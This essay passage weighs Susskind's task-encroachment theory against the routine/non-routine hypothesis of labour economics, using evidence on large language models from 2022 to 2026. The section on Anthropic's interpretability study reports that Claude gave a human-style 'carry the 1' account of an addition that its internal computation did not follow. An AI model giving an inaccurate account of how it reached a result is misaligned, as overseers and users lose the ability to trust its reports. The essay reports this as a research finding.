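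Go has a definite winner, however, and a program can play itself millions of times to learn what works. In most other tasks the evidence is less direct, because nobody can easily read the rules out of a neural network. Autor raised this with Susskind, who answered that it strengthened his case, because if nobody can verify that a machine's rules resemble ours, economists need an explanation that allows the rules to differ. This answer supports keeping the second explanation open, but it does not support the June 2018 draft's statement that the rules, "on inspection", do not resemble human ones, because neural networks are difficult to inspect.

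### Routinisable tasks

Susskind replaces the ALM hypothesis with one that distinguishes tasks by whether they are routinisable. A task is routinisable if somebody can compose a routine that lets a machine do it, whether or not people do it that way. Under this hypothesis, machines substitute for workers in routinisable tasks and complement them in the rest, and the set of routinisable tasks changes over time.

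Every routine task is also routinisable, because a programmer can give the machine the rules that humans follow. Some non-routine tasks are routinisable too, using different rules. If machines could follow only rules that resembled human ones, the routinisable tasks would be just the routine ones, and Susskind's hypothesis would be equivalent to the ALM hypothesis. His version therefore contains the ALM hypothesis as a special case. He thinks this special case was roughly true of the expert systems of the 1980s.

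The greater generality makes the hypothesis harder to test. An economist could test whether a task was routine before a machine existed to do it, by asking the people who did it to explain how, or by using the Labor Department's scores. It is much harder to tell whether a task is routinisable until somebody has built a machine that does it. If that is the only test, the first half of the hypothesis amounts to little more than the claim that machines can replace people where machines can do the work.

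Susskind replies that one should examine each task for features that make it easier or harder for a machine, given the technology of the day. How well people can explain the task is still one such feature, though he thinks it is becoming a weaker signal. He does not list the others, and in 2018 he referred readers to other economists' work on what machine learning can do. By 2021 he was describing with approval a newer group of models that leave the boundary open and use data to locate it. With this reply, Susskind keeps the concept from being empty but concedes that it cannot forecast much on its own. It is most useful as a warning against treating the present boundary as permanent.

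### Driverless cars and invisible tracks

Autor responded to the most famous of the failed forecasts in his 2014 paper. He pointed out that Google's driverless car navigated by comparing sensor data with maps that people had painstakingly prepared, showing the position of every road, signal and sign. The car could not drive on a road missing from its maps. He wrote that it was "more akin to a train running on invisible tracks", although it looked as adaptable as a human driver.

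Susskind replied in the thesis that a machine's worth depends on how well it does the task, so marking it down for its method is "disproportionately non-consequentialist". He also argued that Autor had described exactly what the ALM hypothesis overlooked. In 2004, Levy and Murnane had doubted that anyone could discover "the set of rules that can replicate the driver's behaviour" in a left turn across traffic. Google's engineers used maps and sensors instead, so they did not need to replicate that behaviour.

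The second reply is sound, but neither reply quite addresses scope. A car that needs a map made in advance does a narrower task than a human driver, who can drive in an unfamiliar town, and Susskind accepted that the cars of 2016 had this limit.

The limit has mattered less than Autor's comparison suggested. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, also has to map an area in detail before it offers rides there, and its cars check the map against what their sensors detect. Yet it now runs a paid driverless service in several American cities, and city traffic was the example that Autor, Levy and Murnane chose in 2003. Susskind was right that a car can drive without following a human driver's rules.

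### Task encroachment and wages

Autor's optimism depended on the claim that tasks machines cannot do become more valuable as machines improve. Susskind does not dispute this, but he asks who will do those tasks. If machines can also do much non-routine work, fewer tasks offer workers a "refuge" than economists had supposed, and the number falls as machines gradually take over more of them, a process he calls task encroachment. Education does not guarantee that a worker will find work in the tasks that remain. Susskind (2020), in *Work in the digital economy*, counts the "skill-blindness" of technological change among the consequences.

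Susskind's thesis offers some evidence that machines had begun to take over non-routine work. Autor and Brendan Price had extended the 2003 task data to 2009, and routine work kept declining as expected. But non-routine analytic and interactive work also fell between 2000 and 2006, which the ALM hypothesis did not predict. Susskind suggested, only as a possible explanation, that machines might be taking over this work too. The timing fits poorly with this explanation, because the image classifiers and Go programs he cites came about a decade later. His later papers leave it out.

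Susskind (2017), in *A Model of Technological Unemployment*, works out what would happen to wages if encroachment continued. The model has two kinds of machine. "Traditional" capital does tasks that workers never do, and makes their work more valuable. "Advanced" capital can do the workers' own tasks. Each good requires one task of each sort, so that output is

x = z₁ˢ · z₂¹⁻ˢ

where workers or advanced capital perform z₁, traditional capital performs z₂, and s, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the first task. Susskind arranges the z₁ tasks on a line from 0 to 1, from simple to complex, and assumes that workers' advantage over machines increases along it. Firms then use advanced capital for everything below some cut-off, c, and workers for everything above it.

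Workers' share of national income in the model is s(1 − c), where c is the fraction of tasks that machines do, starting with the simplest, and s is the share workers would receive if machines did none. If s is one half, workers receive 30 per cent of income when machines do 40 per cent of the tasks and 10 per cent when machines do 80 per cent. In the optimistic case, traditional capital improves, which raises the returns to workers and machines in the same proportion and leaves c unchanged. Improvements in advanced capital raise c and so reduce workers' share.

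In this model, wages fall along with workers' share of income, even though total income grows, because at the cut-off a worker and a machine must cost the same for the same amount of work. The wage there therefore equals the rental price of advanced capital multiplied by the worker's productivity and divided by the machine's. If the machine's productivity doubles and nothing else changes, the wage halves. Susskind lets machine productivity grow without limit while workers' productivity stays the same, and lets people invest their savings in more advanced capital. The economy then settles only when the cut-off reaches 1. Wages fall towards zero, and the owners of capital receive all the income. Autor and Anna Salomons, who took the more hopeful view, acknowledged that workers in this model have "no place left to hide".

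The result depends on several severe assumptions. If workers became more productive as fast as machines did, the wage would not fall relative to the rental price of a machine. In the model, the stock of traditional capital is also fixed, and nobody invents new goods or tasks. Susskind illustrates the path to zero with a computer simulation, but says in a footnote that it does not work for every choice of numbers. The economists Mookherjee and Ray have a model in which automation also drives labour's share of income to zero, yet real wages could rise indefinitely. The conclusion that labour's share falls to zero is therefore more secure than the conclusion that wages do, though neither model shows that actual economies are heading that way.

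Susskind justifies his ordering of tasks by saying that the most complex ones draw on people's creative, problem-solving and interpersonal faculties, which are so far the hardest to automate. Oddly, this is very close to the 2003 paper's list of non-routine analytic and interactive tasks. The model meant to replace the strong reading of the ALM hypothesis therefore keeps the weak reading, though workers' protection is now temporary.

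Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo had argued that when machines displace workers, labour becomes cheap, which gives firms a reason to invent new tasks in which people have the advantage. They contrasted people with horses, which had no advantage in new and complex tasks and so found no new work once engines replaced them. Susskind objects that this assumes what needs explaining. Horses became cheap too, and nobody invented new work for them, so the theory must explain why new tasks would suit people and continue to suit them as machines improve.

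He takes more seriously the possibility that richer consumers will want different things. In the thesis he adapts John Stuart Mill's remark that "demand for commodities is not demand for labour" to argue that demand for a good is demand for the tasks that go into making it. Encroachment will hurt workers less than the model implies if people spend more on goods and services whose tasks workers still do best, and more if spending shifts towards things that machines make best.

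## Large language models as a test, 2022 to 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, after Susskind had made his case against the ALM hypothesis. The large language models behind it are neural networks that learn to predict the next word in a huge body of text, and developers then train them further to give useful answers. They draft contracts, write code and make jokes, and nobody can state the full rules for any of these tasks. This makes them a good test of Susskind's argument, but the result depends on which part of the argument one tests. A model could do non-routine work by following the same tacit rules as people. Even if its methods were very different from ours, the distinction between tacit and explicit knowledge might still predict whose jobs it affects.

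### What the models can do

The strong reading of the ALM hypothesis, that machines cannot do non-routine tasks, has not held up. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes in half its attempts. On METR's mostly software tasks, the horizon was about an hour in March 2025. METR's original chart showed it doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In November 2026 METR added tasks that take people far longer, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the models were still improving fast and becoming harder to measure.

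OpenAI's GDPval covers a wider range of work. Its 1,320 tasks come from 44 occupations, including editors, compliance officers and estate agents, and experts compare each model's work with a professional's. In the first results, from 2025, they rated the best model's work as good as or better than the professional's 47.6 per cent of the time. The top model later reached roughly 74 per cent. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* includes models released up to November 2026, but it ranks them only against one another, so it does not show how they now compare with professionals.

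The models do less well at judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, as Newsroom America reported. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Performance inside companies also lags behind the benchmarks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared task lengths extrapolated from METR's chart with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own research work. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

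Some tasks are still harder for models than others, but the dividing line is no longer between routine and non-routine work. Programming is non-routine, and models are very good at it because a computer can check whether a program works. They are weaker where success is hard to define or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. Susskind had told economists to look for features that make a task easier for machines, but he did not list them. Ease of checking appears to be one, and it has little to do with whether people can explain how they do the task.

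### Where the models' methods come from

Much of a language model's training supports the first explanation, that machines recover the tacit rules people follow. To predict the next sentence of a diagnosis or a contract, a model has to pick up regularities in doctors' and lawyers' writing, including some that the writers could not state. Human raters then compare the model's answers, and developers train it to produce the kind they prefer. Raters need not explain their preferences, so the model also picks up their tacit judgement.

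Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and the training strengthens whatever led to good ones. Newsroom America credits it with the gains in coding and mathematics, where software can check the answers. It requires a way to mark answers but no worked examples, so a model can arrive at methods that nobody showed it. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described an experimental model, R1-Zero, which it had rewarded only for correct final answers and for following a set layout. The model's accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent during the training. Its written working also mixed languages and was hard to read, which nobody had intended.

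R1-Zero fits the second explanation, that a machine's rules need not resemble ours. But it is a less clear case than AlphaGo Zero, because DeepSeek started from a model that had learned from a great deal of human mathematics.

### Passing on tacit knowledge

If models do pick up experts' tacit knowledge, they should be able to pass it on. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found evidence of this in *Generative AI at Work* (2025), a study of 5,172 customer-support agents at a software company. The company gradually introduced an assistant that suggested replies during conversations. Its developers had trained it on past conversations labelled by outcome and by whether the agent was a top performer.

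Agents with the assistant resolved 15 per cent more problems an hour on average. Beginners and weaker agents gained most, while the best and most experienced agents became slightly faster but their quality fell a little. Agents with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who worked without it. The weaker agents' wording also became more like that of the stronger agents. When the software went down, agents who had used it still worked faster than they had before they started using it, so they had apparently learned something rather than just copied its suggestions.

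In that study the expertise stayed inside the software. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tried to put such expertise into words in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*. They used conversations between maths tutors and young pupils, each ending with a pupil's mistake, and had a novice tutor's reply and an expert's reply to each mistake. Earlier researchers had interviewed four expert tutors and turned their accounts into a three-step guide. Cho and colleagues gave 320 of the conversations to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and asked it to extract how the experts think. It produced an eight-step guide.

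They then recruited people who had never tutored maths, gave them one of several guides or none, and asked them to reply to pupils' mistakes. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and caring. Without a guide, novices scored 0.84 points below the experts. The experts' own guide cut the gap to 0.43, and the guide drawn from conversations closed it. Cho and colleagues conclude that experts know more than they can tell, as Polanyi wrote, and that a language model can help put some of that knowledge into words.

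The scores support a narrower conclusion. The guide from conversations clearly beat the experts' guide on caring, but the two did not differ significantly on usefulness. One step in the guide from conversations was to begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort, which is already familiar advice to teachers. About 60 per cent of the replies written with that guide opened with something like "Good try". When GPT-4o itself wrote the replies, tips from two university teaching websites did about as well overall as the guide from conversations, although they did worse on usefulness. The scoring is also a weakness, because eight experienced tutors broadly agreed with GPT-4o about which replies were better but agreed less about which were useful.

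Both studies fit the first explanation, since a machine learned something from experts' behaviour that helped other people act more like experts. But a useful guide to how tutors think is not evidence of how GPT-4o produces its own replies.

### How Claude adds two numbers

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic traced which internal features of Claude 3.5 Haiku were active as it answered a question, and which features influenced which others. One example was the sum 36 + 59.

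At school, people learn to add the units first. Six and nine make 15, so they write down 5 and carry 1, then add 3, 5 and the carried 1 to get 9, which gives 95. Claude did something else, along two paths at once:

1. One path estimated the size of the answer, at somewhere around 92.
2. The other worked out only the last digit. It had in effect memorised that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 makes a number ending in 5.
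3. The model then combined the two results. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described carrying the 1. It had learned that explanation from human writing, while its method of adding had developed separately during training.

Addition is about as routine as a task can be, because its rule is explicit and textbooks state it repeatedly. Susskind argued that a machine can use different rules from people when people cannot state their own, but this model did so for a task whose rule people had already stated. Its method partly resembles mental arithmetic, in which people also estimate the sum and check the last digit, but it differs from the method given in the model's own explanation.

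The study also partly answers Autor's objection that nobody can verify what rules a neural network follows. Researchers can now verify them in some cases, but the Anthropic team got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and adding two-digit numbers is far simpler than making a legal argument.

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, argues that such efforts can never be complete. Cheng reasons that human-readable rules that fully described a language model would amount to an expert system, and that because expert systems are weaker than language models, no such set of rules exists. The comparison is weak because expert systems contained only the rules experts could state. Their failure is little evidence about a much larger set that nobody has written. Cheng also holds that tacit knowledge cannot be written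 down even in principle, because it consists of many variables that continuously affect one another. The tutoring guide suggests that people can write down at least a useful part of it.

The evidence on methods is therefore mixed, largely because the two explanations concern different things. The first describes fairly well where much of a language model's knowledge comes from, while the second better describes how the model may compute with that knowledge. Susskind tends to present machines as doing tasks in a "fundamentally different way", which plays down how much today's models draw on human work.

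### Young workers and experience

The distinction between tacit and explicit knowledge may still help to predict who loses work. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen tracked American workers through payroll records after ChatGPT's release. Among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment fell by 13 per cent relative to less exposed work. The decline was concentrated where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them. Older workers in the same occupations had no similar fall in employment.

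Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen suggest that AI replaces book knowledge first. Young graduates have plenty of that but have not yet learned the tricks that come with experience. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) cites a study by Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum that found a similar pattern. They used job advertisements to identify firms that had adopted AI, and found that these firms cut early-career hiring by 22 per cent from 2023. They call this seniority-biased technological change.

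Neither study measured tacit knowledge, so experience could protect workers for other reasons. For example, firms may find it easier to stop hiring than to dismiss people. Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom also hit technology firms at about the same time. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen compared workers within the same firms to allow for such shocks, and the decline remained. But in October 2025, researchers at the Yale Budget Lab reported no discernible disruption from AI in the overall mix of American occupations. The two findings are compatible because workers in their early twenties in a few occupations are a small part of the labour force.

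In the customer-support study, AI made experience less important by passing it on to beginners, yet customer service is one of the occupations where young people's employment fell. Both results can be true, because a firm whose beginners become more productive may need fewer of them. But if AI assistants keep getting better at passing on experience, the protection that experience gives older workers may not last.

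The old predictions do badly across occupations. Schaal used language models to score about 19,000 work tasks on four features thought to affect how easily AI can do them: how much people vary in ability, how much tacit knowledge the task needs, how much digital data exists, and how efficient the brain is at it compared with a neural network. Management, science and engineering came out as the most exposed, and maintenance, farming and construction as the least. In 2003 Autor, Levy and Murnane had expected computers to complement managers and people who form and test hypotheses. Schaal's index is a forecast and doesn't measure jobs lost, and its scores came from the same kind of model whose effects it predicts. But it agrees fairly closely with an earlier index based on what GPT-4 could speed up.

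### Expertise instead of routine

Autor has meanwhile developed a different way to predict the effects of automation. In *Expertise* (2025), he and Neil Thompson argue that the effects depend on whether a machine takes over the more expert or the less expert parts of a job. If it takes over the less expert parts, the remaining work demands more skill. Fewer people can do it, so pay rises and employment falls. If it takes over the expert parts, more people qualify for the job, so pay falls and employment rises.

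Autor and Thompson's main example compares accounting clerks with inventory clerks. Computers took over routine tasks in both jobs. Accounting clerks lost their simpler tasks and kept the harder problems, and their pay rose while their numbers fell. Inventory clerks lost the tasks that had required the most expertise, and their pay fell while their numbers rose. Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across American occupations over four decades, estimating the expertise each task required from the words in its description.

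This theory explains why automating routine work so often reduced employment in an occupation while raising its pay, which the 2003 model could not explain. It also avoids predicting which tasks machines can do. The theory fits the fall in young people's employment if AI is taking the simpler parts of professional jobs and leaving work that beginners cannot yet do. Its prediction about pay fits less well so far, since Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment had adjusted much more than wages.

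### What Susskind thinks will remain

By 2025 Susskind was writing about the "collapse in applicability" of the distinction between routine and non-routine tasks. He thought the mistake was drawing any fixed line, and he made the same criticism of the popular claim that machines cannot do work requiring social intelligence. In his January 2026 lecture, he told economists to stop asking what the limits of AI might be and to start by assuming task encroachment.

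However, the results on young workers and on checkable tasks suggest that even temporary distinctions between tasks can be informative, for instance to someone choosing a career.

Susskind accepts that people would have work even if machines could do every task better. One reason is comparative advantage. He imagines that Lionel Messi is also the world's fastest knitter. Messi should still play football and leave knitting to others, because each hour of knitting would mean giving up an hour of much more valuable football. People might likewise keep some tasks, although those tasks might not pay enough to live on.

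Another reason is that customers sometimes care who does a task. Richard Susskind had struggled to think of work that is valuable in itself, but his son offers several examples. Chess became more popular after computers surpassed the best players, because spectators enjoy human achievement. People pay more for hand-made furniture. And some want a person's empathy, which Susskind divides into two parts:

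- **Cognitive empathy** is understanding what someone else feels. He thinks machines have made great progress at this and in many cases outperform people.
- **Affective empathy** is feeling it with them. Here he sees no progress, and expects none unless machines become conscious.

A dying patient may want someone to share their suffering as well as relieve it, and a machine that only recognises suffering cannot share it. Susskind thinks professionals often overextend this point, since few people value empathy when they pay for groceries or file a tax return. He also expects tastes to change. Someone who prefers a human doctor might change their mind if the machine's diagnoses became much better.

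The limit is slightly in tension with his advice to stop drawing lines between what machines can and cannot do. Most of it concerns what customers want rather than what machines can do, so it is consistent with task encroachment. However, the claim about affective empathy is partly about machines. It is also uncertain how much of the market depends on such empathy, because a customer may be satisfied with a convincing imitation.

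Susskind's last reason is moral. Some people believe that a human ought to pass a prison sentence or decide to fire a weapon, however well a machine would do it. Others want a person involved because people can explain their decisions. Susskind finds this argument weak, since a doctor pressed to explain a diagnosis soon falls back on intuition, and machines may come to give clearer reasons. The Anthropic study complicates his reply, because Claude's explanation of how it did a sum was clear but wrong.

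In his April 2026 lecture *A World Without Work*, which shares its title with his book, Susskind (2026) considers whether the remaining work would be enough. He distinguishes frictional unemployment, where jobs exist but people lack the skills for them, live in the wrong place or do not want them, from structural unemployment, where there are too few jobs. He thinks structural unemployment is possible but not inevitable, and expects that it would come as a gradual "withering" of demand for human work.

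### Acemoglu's opposite conclusion

Daron Acemoglu starts from much the same premise as Susskind but reaches a different conclusion. His essay "Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right" appeared in July 2026 in the first issue of The Humanist Review, *People & Technology* (2026). Huxiu published a Chinese translation in October, *诺贝尔奖得主：如果我们开发得当，AI 不会威胁我们的工作机会* (2026). Acemoglu argues that human and machine intelligence differ in kind, because people learn from a few examples, form hypotheses, test them in the world and watch one another, while AI models find patterns in enormous quantities of data. He thinks it is futile to make one imitate the other and more sensible to combine them, as Steve Jobs and Steve Wozniak combined design and engineering at Apple.

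Acemoglu's main historical example would support Susskind's argument. James and Janet Baker, the founders of Dragon Systems, gave up trying to build grammar and meaning into speech recognition and had software predict the best-matching text instead. By 1997, the year of Deep Blue's victory, their program was about 95 per cent accurate. Acemoglu, who has used it ever since because of an injury to his arms, says that ordinary users saw little improvement over the next two decades. This was partly because of takeovers and a bankruptcy, and partly because users still had to check everything, since one wrong word can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

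Acemoglu expects the same slow progress from AI. In 2024 he estimated that it would take over no more than 5 per cent of human work within ten years. He reckoned that about 20 per cent of work could be automated and that firms would automate a quarter of it in that time. He admits that models have since improved faster than he expected. Guggenheim (2026) reports in *AI's Economic Reckoning* that he called it likely that 10 per cent of jobs would be displaced within a decade. The two estimates are not strictly comparable, because the first measures work and the second measures jobs, but he seems less confident than he was that the effects will be small.

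Human and machine intelligence work differently, but they complement each other only as long as each contributes something the other lacks. Deep Blue played chess quite differently from Kasparov and still beat him. For some years afterwards, a person working with a chess computer could beat a computer alone, and Kasparov promoted this as a model for other work. Then in 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself chess within a day and beat the best existing program in a hundred-game match without losing a game. Susskind doubts that a human partner now adds anything.

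Acemoglu's better argument is that developers can choose what to build. A company could make a tool that predicts which pupils will struggle and gives the forecast to their teacher, or it could try to replace the teacher. In *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) argue that firms neglect the first kind of tool because of poor incentives, past investments and an ideology that favours automation. They consider nine kinds of policy to correct this, including tax reform and legal protection for workers' expertise. In an October Twitter exchange collected in Gans's *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (2026), Acemoglu adds that AI laboratories may be producing "distorted intelligence rather than superintelligence".

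Susskind usually treats encroachment as something that happens to workers, whereas Acemoglu thinks it partly results from decisions. Policy could well influence which tools companies build first. It would be harder to limit a tool to assisting workers once it could do the whole job more cheaply, and Acemoglu's case is weakest for tasks where tools are already close to doing that.
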